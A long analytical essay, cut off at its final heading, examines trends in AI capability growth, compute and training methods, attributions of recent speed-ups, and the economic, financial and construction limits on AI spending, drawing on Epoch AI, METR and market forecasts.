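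Growth then slowed sharply. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run by then would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The 3.4-month estimate also depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which was an outlier. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered many more models and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. From AlexNet to GPT-4, compute grew about 5.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the years since 2020.

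The fastest growth was temporary, but compute never returned to its pre-2012 pace of doubling roughly every two years. The burst is also little use for judging how spending affects capability, because METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2 in 2019 and there is no common scale for comparing an image classifier with a Go program.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the next acceleration to April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90% faster. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

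One input, chip sales, jumped in 2023, about a year before the acceleration. But the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing at its usual rate, so if the new chips caused the acceleration, they did so through experiments, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning at run time.

The April date looks too early for reasoning models, since OpenAI released its first in September. The date may be partly an artefact of the fit. In a report from April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its four capability measures, using only the earlier data, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A method that forces the two lines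 to meet cannot represent a jump, so it would put the bend too early.

Some of the improvement came before reasoning models, though. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in May 2024, a score of 132, five points above GPT-4 Turbo in April. The uncertainty range for Gemini's score is 125 to 134, so the gain could be smaller than five points.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks. Software can check the answers to these tasks, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

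### Why reinforcement learning could only catch up once

Reinforcement learning started with a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budget. They could do so only until the share became large. Suppose total training compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year and reinforcement learning by a larger factor $R$. The time it takes to go from a share $s_0$ to a share $s_1$ is

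$$D = \frac{\ln(s_1/s_0)}{\ln(R/G)} \text{ years}.$$

If total compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every six months, reinforcement learning's share of the total rises from 1% to 50% in 1.3 years. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total. If the faster growth in reinforcement learning compute made capability improve faster, the capability trend should then return to its old slope.

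Companies don't publish the starting share, but the formula isn't very sensitive to it. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% would prolong the catch-up by nine months. Better hardware could also prolong it a little. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that Nvidia's newer racks of 72 linked chips help reinforcement learning more than they help pretraining.

According to the same comment, reinforcement learning had already almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. If the acceleration ended soon afterwards, it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. If horizons instead doubled every 3.5 months for two years before returning to a doubling every seven months, they would be about eleven times as long as on the old trend, a gain of two years. In either case, if the argument is right, growth will return to the slower pace,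 probably in 2026 or 2027.

### No slowdown in the 2026 data

Growth in METR's time horizons did not slow in early 2026. The horizon was two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is a doubling every two and a half months. Even at the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be about five months.

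Some readers of METR's data thought they saw the predicted slowdown in horizons at 80% reliability. After o3, growth in these horizons seemed to return to its earlier rate, while growth in the 50% horizons kept speeding up. The two had previously risen together, so the divergence could be an early sign of a change or a quirk of a test suite that was running out of hard tasks.

Epoch AI's April report found no bend in the trend either. A faster, constant slope fitted the reasoning models best, but several curves that keep steepening fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate could not be determined from the data. By May, METR could no longer measure the best models reliably with its suite.

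So the forecast was wrong about the frontier in the first of its two years. It could still be right about reinforcement learning, because something else sped up in 2026 and may have hidden the slowdown.

### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026, by a factor of about seven in their main fit. According to Techkoll, METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

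The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw calls this the null hypothesis. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually put the longest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems and then do a larger training run.

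OpenAI also had spare chips. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in 2025, yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A company with spare chips can increase its pretraining compute very quickly for a while, much as developers did with reinforcement learning.

A rough calculation supports gw. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. OpenAI's loss at the end of 2025 was close to GPT-4's, so averaging this fall over the three and a half years since GPT-4 gives 0.03 or 0.04 a year. The loss had fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were about a year apart. The recent fall looks extraordinary mainly because the loss had barely changed just before it. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for the catch-up account, because each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last, so a steady programme would have slowed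 down too.

Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. A catch-up by OpenAI would explain this difference, but not why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, if it did. The companies tested their models on different text, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

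Better compute efficiency is another possible explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, saying that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and less of it from using more compute. This is compatible with gw's account, since two years of delayed research would also show up as an efficiency gain. Forecasts depend on the source of the efficiency, because gains from a backlog of ideas would end when the backlog ran out, but a permanently faster way of finding ideas would keep producing gains.

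AI could be that faster way, but OpenAI's chief scientist seems to expect most of its effect on pretraining to come later. Lorica reports that the scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities had grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR thinks AI help with research probably caused most of the speed-up.

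Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that this finding is about why progress is *still* fast. METR claims that AI is now the main reason, though progress may first have picked up for a mix of reasons. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's grounds for this claim. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

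The distinction fits what outsiders thought at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He also noted that compute prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

**Faster growth in compute** seems unlikely. dprkay (2026) says in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR is confident training compute did not start growing faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also assumes that only research labour accelerated.

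A single jump from a larger model could still account for part of the change. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a tier above its Opus models. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was about 1.6 times the old one, or 1.7 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later. These fits support METR's conclusion that a jump alone doesn't explain the change, but they make the lasting acceleration smaller. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, but doesn't rule out noise because the error bars are wide.

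**The late arrival of reinforcement learning.** nostalgebraist points out that if AI help had added a second speedup to the one in 2024, the frontier should now be advancing at four times its original pace, but it isn't, because each company sped up only once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. Epoch AI's scores support the earlier half of this account.

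| Company and period | First and last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2022 to April 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo | 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2024 to August 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5 | 17 |
| Anthropic, July 2023 to February 2024 | Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus | 12 |
| Anthropic, February 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 |

OpenAI's pace rose sharply in 2024, while Anthropic's hardly changed. Each slope is based on only two models, and the uncertainty on Claude 2's score alone is nearly 20 points, so only the contrast between the companies is very informative.

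The timing is the weak point in nostalgebraist's explanation, because Anthropic had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. Anthropic therefore can't have adopted the method late, though it may have waited longer before spending heavily on it.

**AI help with research.** Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help. If training compute doesn't grow faster, all the extra growth has to come from algorithmic efficiency. In the worked example, algorithms would have to add 5.2 doublings a year instead of 1.6, or 3.3 times as many. Cotra, using slightly different assumptions, gets 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty.

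Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and both numbers are very uncertain.

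Some of the extra labour could be human. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One called it the most important factor, and the other called it one of the two most important. A third researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it didn't involve AI.

Davidson accepts that AI labour caused most of the speed-up, but thinks that reinforcement learning also made a given amount of research produce more progress. He adds that anyone who doubts the effect of AI labour has to attribute more of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, since something caused it. He sees the speed-up as evidence against the strongest form of the view that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold research back, because labour accelerated and compute did not. The speed-up doesn't rule out a shortage later.

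### Why the loss bent and the capability indices didn't

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's combined score, bends in early 2026 as OpenAI's loss does. METR researchers expected they might, because a model that predicts text better is probably more intelligent in at least some respects.

On 5 December 2026, three of them, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation in a research note. According to Techkoll's summary, a model's benchmark results depend on how good its base model is and how well it uses extra output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. These can improve at different times. Models can use tokens flexibly in both indices, so the indices reflect both kinds of progress, while pretraining loss reflects only the quality of the base model. The note adds that the balance between the two kinds of progress has varied across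 OpenAI's models.

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models became much better at using long chains of reasoning, while their base models hardly improved. In 2026, the base models improved quickly. If overall capability kept rising at the same pace, the gains from longer reasoning must have become smaller. A burst in pretraining would then have hidden the slowdown in reinforcement learning expected from the catch-up argument.

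METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis and says that its notes get less review than its research reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving OpenAI's models from different years the same small number of output tokens. If it is correct, the models' scores under that limit should have stayed nearly flat until early 2026 and then risen steeply.

Alternatively, dprkay suspects that indices like the ECI may be biased towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and companies train their models in response to the benchmarks.

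### Which explanations predict a return to the old slope

| Explanation | Does the old slope return? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining and unused chips at OpenAI | Yes, when the backlog runs out | OpenAI's loss flattens although its compute keeps growing |
| A larger model at Anthropic | Yes, after one jump | Later models follow a line parallel to the old one |
| Reinforcement learning scaled up later at Anthropic | Yes, when its share stops rising | Progress slows while researchers stay as productive as before |
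| More researchers | Yes, if hiring slows | Progress follows headcount |
| AI help that stays at one level | Yes, gradually | Efficiency gains slow although staff still report large benefits |
| AI help that keeps growing | No | Each new model speeds up research more than the last |

Efficiency is not in the table because all of these except the larger model can produce it. The two rows on AI help need explanation because people often assume that any speed-up from AI would last.

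In Whitfill and colleagues' version of the ideas equation with researchers included, a permanent tenfold increase in research labour does not permanently raise the growth rate of efficiency. Progress speeds up, uses up ideas faster and then settles back to its old rate. The lasting effect is a higher level of efficiency, by a factor of

$$10^{\,\alpha\lambda/\beta} = 10^{\,0.67 \times 0.95} \approx 4.3.$$

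In the worked example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so a 4.3-fold gain equals about seven months of ordinary progress. The two-year surge in spending produced roughly the same gain. A tenfold increase in research labour, held at that level, would therefore have much the same effect as a burst of investment.

The new slope lasts only if the models' help keeps growing, which it may well do as they improve. dprkay sees cost as a near-term obstacle. At OpenAI, daily token use by a researcher near the top tenth of users roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to \$7,500 at list price. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings would be affordable. Cheaper tokens would allow more, though dprkay expects such savings to delay this limit by perhaps a few months.

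## Why spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy

AI companies' budgets have grown several times faster than the economy that ultimately pays for them. The argument that this can't last has three steps:

- AI spending grows much faster than economic output, so it takes up a rising share of output.
- That share has a maximum, because people also need food, housing and everything else.
- Once spending reaches the maximum, it can grow no faster than output does.

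Few people dispute the logic. The disagreements are about how high the maximum is, whether something else will slow spending first, and whether AI could make output grow much faster.

### How many years are left

Let $s$ be the present share of output, $s_{\max}$ the highest possible share, and $g_S$ and $g_Y$ the continuous growth rates of spending and output. The share grows at the difference between the two rates, so the time left is

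$$\text{years remaining} = \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/s)}{g_S - g_Y}.$$

The best available proxy for AI spending is the big cloud companies' capital spending, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives the October 2026 forecast by the market-research firm TrendForce for Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects the nine to spend \$957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over \$1.5 trillion in 2027, about 60% more than in 2026.

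Epoch AI used \$117 trillion as world output for 2023 in a forecasting model. At the model's average growth rate of 2.6% a year, output would be about \$126 trillion in 2026, which puts the nine companies' share at 0.76%. The table assumes that output grows 5% a year from now on, including inflation, and that spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling.

| Spending growth per year | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
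|---|---|---|---|
| 106%, as in 2026 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 60%, as forecast for 2027 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 8.8 | 12.1 |

If spending grows 60% a year, it passes 1% of world output in 2027 and 5% around the start of 2031, when it would be \$7.9 trillion a year. Because this growth is exponential, doubling the assumed ceiling on spending as a share of world output delays the date spending reaches it by only 20 months. A 10% error in the estimate of world output moves the dates by less than three months.

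The growth rate matters more, and it need not stay constant until spending hits the ceiling. If spending outgrows output by the forecast margin in 2027 and that margin then halves every year, spending's share of world output would level off at about 1.8%, well below 5%. Spending growth must slow eventually, but a shortage of chips or electricity, or disappointment with AI, could slow it much sooner.

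### Forecasts of slower growth have been wrong before

TrendForce's expected drop from 106% growth to 60% would be a large slowdown, but its earlier forecasts were much too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US\$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied growth of only about 24% for 2026. In May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) raised the total to \$830 billion. The later forecasts added ByteDance, but that explains only a small part of the difference of more than \$400 billion between the first forecast and the latest.

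TrendForce said in August that spending growth might slow in 2027 because it would be starting from a higher base, and that this would not mean a decline in AI investment. Spending would still rise by more dollars than in any earlier year, but a fall in annual growth from 106% to 60% would lengthen its doubling time from 11.5 months to almost 18.

Spending so far is roughly in line with the 2026 forecast. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) finds from the accounts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that they spent over \$210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They had spent more than \$515 billion since January and expected a full-year total of \$720–740 billion. That leaves \$205–225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third. Microsoft had cut its plan by \$5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, so supply delays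 explain at least some of the levelling off.

### How much of the money buys more AI

Part of this spending has little to do with AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group saying that the big cloud companies are also expanding general-purpose infrastructure, partly for ordinary cloud customers. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in October 2026 that TrendForce expects AI servers to make up about 81% of the value of all servers in 2027. But the nine companies' total leaves out other builders of AI data centres, as well as what AI developers spend on salaries and electricity. The true share of world output could therefore be somewhat above or below 0.76%.

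Rising prices are a bigger complication. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. It projects that memory and flash storage will take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

When TrendForce published those shares in August, it expected total capital spending to grow 50% in 2027. Together, these figures imply that spending on everything except memory and storage would fall about 9%. If total spending in 2026 is 100, that spending would fall from 53 to $0.32 \times 150 = 48$, while spending on memory and storage would rise from 47 to 102. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory, measured in bits, to grow only 27% in 2027, so most of that increase would come from higher prices. TrendForce has since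 raised its growth forecast to 60%, partly because of more expensive servers and scarce parts. According to 金融界, some suppliers also want payment in advance, which brings forward spending on equipment that will arrive later.

Higher prices bring spending closer to its limit without adding computing power. If memory prices fell again, the same share of economic output would buy much more compute, so the limit on spending does not set a fixed limit on compute.

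### Larger than the railways

Past US infrastructure booms give some idea of how large a share of US output AI investment could reach. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about \$41 billion. In his central case, companies complete 183 gigawatts of US capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. That requires \$10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US output a year, which would be a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms took.

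| US investment boom | Years | Average share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI, central case | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The figures for electrification and highways come from a March draft of the same paper, in which Van Nieuwerburgh put the AI build-out at only 2.8%. The railway and telecoms figures are from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), which also reports his warning that he compiled the historical figures on different bases. For example, the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while the AI figure includes chips. AI spending would still be well ahead of telecoms, but its lead over the railways is less certain.

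The AI figure is also a forecast, and it is sensitive, having risen by almost a third between March and September. The model already assumes that 227 gigawatts of planned capacity will never be finished.

Even this build-out, which would be the largest in US history, implies that growth slows sharply. Five US companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet) spent over \$400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than \$800 billion for 2026. For 2027, Goldman Sachs strategists expected \$1.2 trillion, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026. These sums total \$2.4 trillion, leaving \$7.9 trillion of the \$10.3 trillion for 2028 to 2032. Spending would need to grow only about 10% a year after 2027 to use up the remainder, far below 60% a year. The comparison is rough, because these companies also invest abroad and in things other than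 AI, and other companies will pay for some of the build-out.

### When cash flow runs out

The five companies' combined capital spending grew about 33% a year from 2020 to 2025, then roughly doubled in one year. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 it will for the first time exceed what they can pay for from their combined *operating cash flow*, the cash their businesses generate before they invest in equipment and buildings.

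A company in this position needs outside funding to keep increasing its spending faster than its cash flow, and the amount it needs grows quickly. Suppose spending and cash flow both start at \$800 billion, and spending then grows 60% a year while cash flow grows 20%. The shortfall is \$320 billion in the first year and almost \$900 billion in the second.

In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed \$1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest cloud companies, a group that now includes SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past \$1,3trn by 2027*, reports that S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. In its standard scenario, S&P generally assumes that capital spending will grow more slowly from 2028, as revenue picks up.

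Outside investors are filling the gap. Companies lease data centres from other owners, form joint ventures, or borrow from *private credit* funds, which lend directly instead of through a bank or the bond market. Meta, for example, sold 80% of Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project costing about \$30 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they rent capacity from larger companies and rely on those companies' creditworthiness. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the big cloud companies' additional computing needs will cost \$2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that outside capital will pay for more than half of it.

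Borrowing raises the limit on spending for a while, because the world's savings are much larger than five companies' cash flow. It also makes growth depend on whether lenders expect to be repaid. Private owners commonly borrow 70 to 80% of the cost of a data-centre building, so a modest fall in the building's value could wipe out most of their own stake. AI chips are even riskier collateral than buildings. They lose value quickly as better ones come out, whereas the aircraft that airlines have long leased on similar terms stay useful for decades.

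*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the risks to financial stability as moderate so far. It also says that the boom can continue only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations, and that share prices are far higher than debt markets imply. If lenders lost confidence, spending could stop growing at a much lower share of output than the economy could afford.

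### Carey's ceiling

People have used the ceiling argument to forecast AI since at least 2018, with mixed results. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) applied it to OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year. Because the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising slightly more slowly than compute, by a factor of ten every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

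Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about \$10 million, including earlier test runs. He assumed that the US government would spend at most 1% of the country's output, or \$200 billion, on one experiment. Spending could grow tenfold 4.3 times before reaching that limit, so the trend would have to end within five or six years. He combined the growth rates incorrectly, which makes this estimate four to six months too long. A technology company that could spend \$20 billion would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, giving his overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

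Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but the spending ceiling wasn't what ended it. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the trend stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. Carey's forecast allowed for an experiment costing tens of billions of dollars by 2023, but the training run for GPT-4 cost about \$40 million. He had presented his dates as upper bounds on how long the trend could last, so the forecast didn't fail, but it wasn't much use for predicting when growth would slow.

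The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, later made a similar calculation in a report also called *AI and Compute*. It found that costs on the old trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years. The growth it extrapolated had already stopped by the time the report came out.

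### Cotra's cap and Epoch AI's model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, usually called Bio Anchors, used a similar ceiling. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost \$1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years. Growth would slow as the cost approached 1% of the largest economy's output, and would eventually match that economy's growth. Without this slowdown, the cost would reach 1% in the early 2040s if the economy grew 3% a year.

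Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra was fairly close on companies' willingness to spend. Her large error was on algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. OpenAI's final training runs for the models it released in 2024 cost a total of about \$500 million, so her forecast of \$1 billion for the largest run of 2025 was at least the right order of magnitude. Her forecast that spending would then double every two years looks too slow so far, since Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Nobody can yet test her cap on spending, because the largest training runs still cost far less than 1% of US output.

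Epoch AI's model treated the ceiling as uncertain. It drew the maximum share of world output that anyone would spend on a single training run from a wide range, with an 80% chance that it lies between 0.0137% and 1.46% and a median of 0.14%. Spending in the model bends gradually as it nears the limit:

$$I = L\left(1 - e^{-S/L}\right),$$

where $S$ is what spending would be without a limit, $L$ is the limit and $I$ is actual spending. When $S$ is small compared with $L$, the two kinds of spending are almost equal. By the time $S$ equals $L$, actual spending has reached 63% of the limit and is growing at only 58% of its unconstrained rate. A slowdown would therefore show up in the data well before spending reached the maximum.

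The model's first estimate of growth in spending on the largest runs, 34 to 91% a year, was too low, and Epoch AI replaced it with a higher range within months. The model's ceiling on spending, like Cotra's, remains untested, but spending that grew 3.5-fold a year would soon reach it. At that rate, the model's figure of \$61 million for the largest training run of 2023 becomes \$2.6 billion in 2026, or 0.002% of world output. Spending would then reach the bottom of the range for the ceiling in another 1.6 years, the median in 3.5 and the top in 5.5, so a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the date by less than four years.

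Unless developers devote much more of their compute to final training runs, the limit on total AI spending will stop the growth before the limit on a single run does. The median limit on a single run is about \$180 billion at today's economic output. OpenAI recently used about half its compute for research and development, and about a tenth of that for final runs. At those proportions, a company would have to spend \$3.6 trillion a year on compute to do a \$180 billion run, more than twice what TrendForce expects all nine cloud companies to invest in 2027.

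### War economies

The choice of 1% of output as a ceiling is arbitrary. Countries have spent far more than that when they thought their survival was at stake. US government purchases reached 44% of output in 1945. Carey notes that US defence spending was 15% of output in 1952 and that nuclear weapons had taken about 30% of the defence budget since 1947, which puts nuclear weapons at about 4.5% of output. His main precedent for the 1% ceiling, the Manhattan Project, cost about 1% of one year's output, but this was spread over three years, so it averaged only a third of a per cent a year.

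Governments that saw advanced AI as decisive for national security might well spend several per cent of output on it. But they would raise the money through taxes, and wartime governments also rationed what people could buy, whereas the cloud companies have to persuade investors. Wartime spending also fell quickly as a share of output once the danger had passed.

Even a war economy would not postpone the limit for long. At 60% annual growth, AI spending would rise from 0.76% of world output to 44% in less than ten years. The objection is a good reason to doubt any particular date for the limit, but it doesn't show that the trend can continue indefinitely.

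### Spending that pays for itself

Investors may also accept a much higher share if AI earns enough. According to الاقتصادية, Goldman Sachs estimates that the five US companies will need about \$300 billion a year in AI revenue, or about 0.24% of world output, to break even on their spending. If AI could do a large part of the work that people are now paid to do, companies could earn many times that amount, and investing 5% of world output might be sensible.

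The sceptics' answer is that revenue is a share of output too. If companies can invest at most a fraction $\phi$ of their AI revenue over the long run, and that revenue is a share $r$ of output, then

$$s_{\max} = \phi\, r.$$

Suppose AI companies invest half of their revenue in AI. To spend 5% of world output, they would need revenue equal to 10% of output, or about \$12.6 trillion a year at today's level. To spend 10%, they would need 20%. High profits therefore raise the ceiling on spending, perhaps by a lot, but can't remove it. Investors can fund spending before the expected revenue arrives, as they are doing now, but that makes a sudden stop more likely if the revenue is late.

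### Could AI make the economy grow faster?

The most serious objection is that AI could end the slow growth in output that this argument assumes. If AI made output grow as fast as AI spending, that spending's share of output would stop rising and would not hit a ceiling.

A small increase in economic growth would add little to the time left before spending reaches its ceiling. If spending grows 60% a year and the ceiling is 5% of output, raising output growth from 5% to 10% a year extends that time from 4.5 years to 5.0. Output growth of 30% a year would extend it to 9.1 years. Spending would stay a constant share of output only if output also grew 60% a year. Carey made the same point about the much faster trend of his time, which could have lasted beyond about a decade only if output had grown at least tenfold a year.

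Van Nieuwerburgh notes that investment in AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all measured US economic growth in the last quarter of 2025. This contribution came mostly from building data centres and buying equipment. It doesn't show that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive, and it would disappear if construction stopped growing.

Economists estimate the productivity effect with a rule of thumb that an input adds to economic growth roughly its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI capital earns 1% of world income and grows 60% a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth. If better chips and algorithms are also counted, the effective input grows about eightfold a year and adds about two points. Growth could rise by more if AI is worth much more to the economy than people pay for it, because the rule relies on the two being about equal.

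The gains may also come late. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which companies adopting a new technology first spend heavily on reorganising and on data systems. Measured productivity can fall during this phase, even as the technology improves. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI will eventually transform the economy and still expect spending to slow first. Supporters of the objection can reply that a dip in measured productivity is weak evidence of what AI will do later, and that AI systems capable of replacing most workers might not need years of reorganisation.

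How long spending can outgrow the economy depends on whether AI can take over much of the economy's work before spending reaches its limit. Epoch AI's model put the chance at 57% that developers would have enough compute by 2030 to train AI that could transform the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, though Epoch AI warned that this was not its overall view. At 60% growth, spending would reach 5% of world output around 2030. World output grew at ordinary rates in the model, so the model did not include the possibility that AI would speed up economic growth and raise the limit on spending. If transformative AI came before the limit, faster growth could pay for further increases in spending. If spending reached the limit first, developers would have to rely on cheaper chips and better algorithms to get to transformative AI, because their budgets would grow only about as fast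 as the economy.

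## Chips, power and construction time as limits on what money buys

Compute growth could slow well before AI spending reaches any limit set by the size of the economy. Data centres, power plants and chip factories take years to build, and while supply is short, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of adding compute.

### Why longer waits slow growth

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho define *lead time* as the time between planning an AI project and deploying the resulting model. They argue that lead times get longer as a developer grows, because each new scale requires something slower to build.

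| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under \$30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | \$30 million to \$1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | \$3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | \$10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | \$30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | \$300 billion | 4–5 years |

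Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. In theory a developer could avoid the delay by ordering a thousand times more compute today. But it would cost trillions of dollars, and nobody knows whether it would pay for itself. Edelman and Ho therefore expect companies to grow in stages, building a site, selling what it produces and checking the returns before they commit to the next one.

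When lead times are long, even a company with unlimited money has to order compute well before it can see how its previous expansion turned out. If it wants its compute to grow 2.2-fold a year, which was OpenAI's recent pace, a one-year lead time means ordering 2.2 times as much compute as it has running. A lead time of four and a half years means ordering 35 times as much.

A simple model shows how much waiting for results would slow growth. Let $x$ be the number of tenfold increases in compute from today's level, and suppose each one adds $\ell$ years to the time between a 2.2-fold step and the next. Since $\log_{10} 2.2 = 0.34$,

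$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{0.34}{1+\ell x}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad t = \frac{1}{0.34}\left(x + \frac{\ell x^2}{2}\right).$$

Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute at just over \$15 billion in 2025, so reaching \$1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases.

| Extra wait per tenfold increase | Yearly growth at ten times the 2025 scale | \$1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2× | late 2030 |
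| 4 months | 1.8× | mid-2032 |
| 8 months | 1.6× | early 2034 |
| 1 year | 1.5× | late 2035 |

The first and last rows match Edelman and Ho's dates of around 2030 and 2035. They aren't sure of the one-year figure, and elsewhere in the essay they use eight months and accept that four is plausible.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for results. If the company placed its orders on the old schedule without waiting, a year of extra construction time per tenfold increase would make the trillion-dollar cluster only 1.8 years late. The argument therefore depends on whether companies wait for results before ordering.

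### Companies are ordering years ahead

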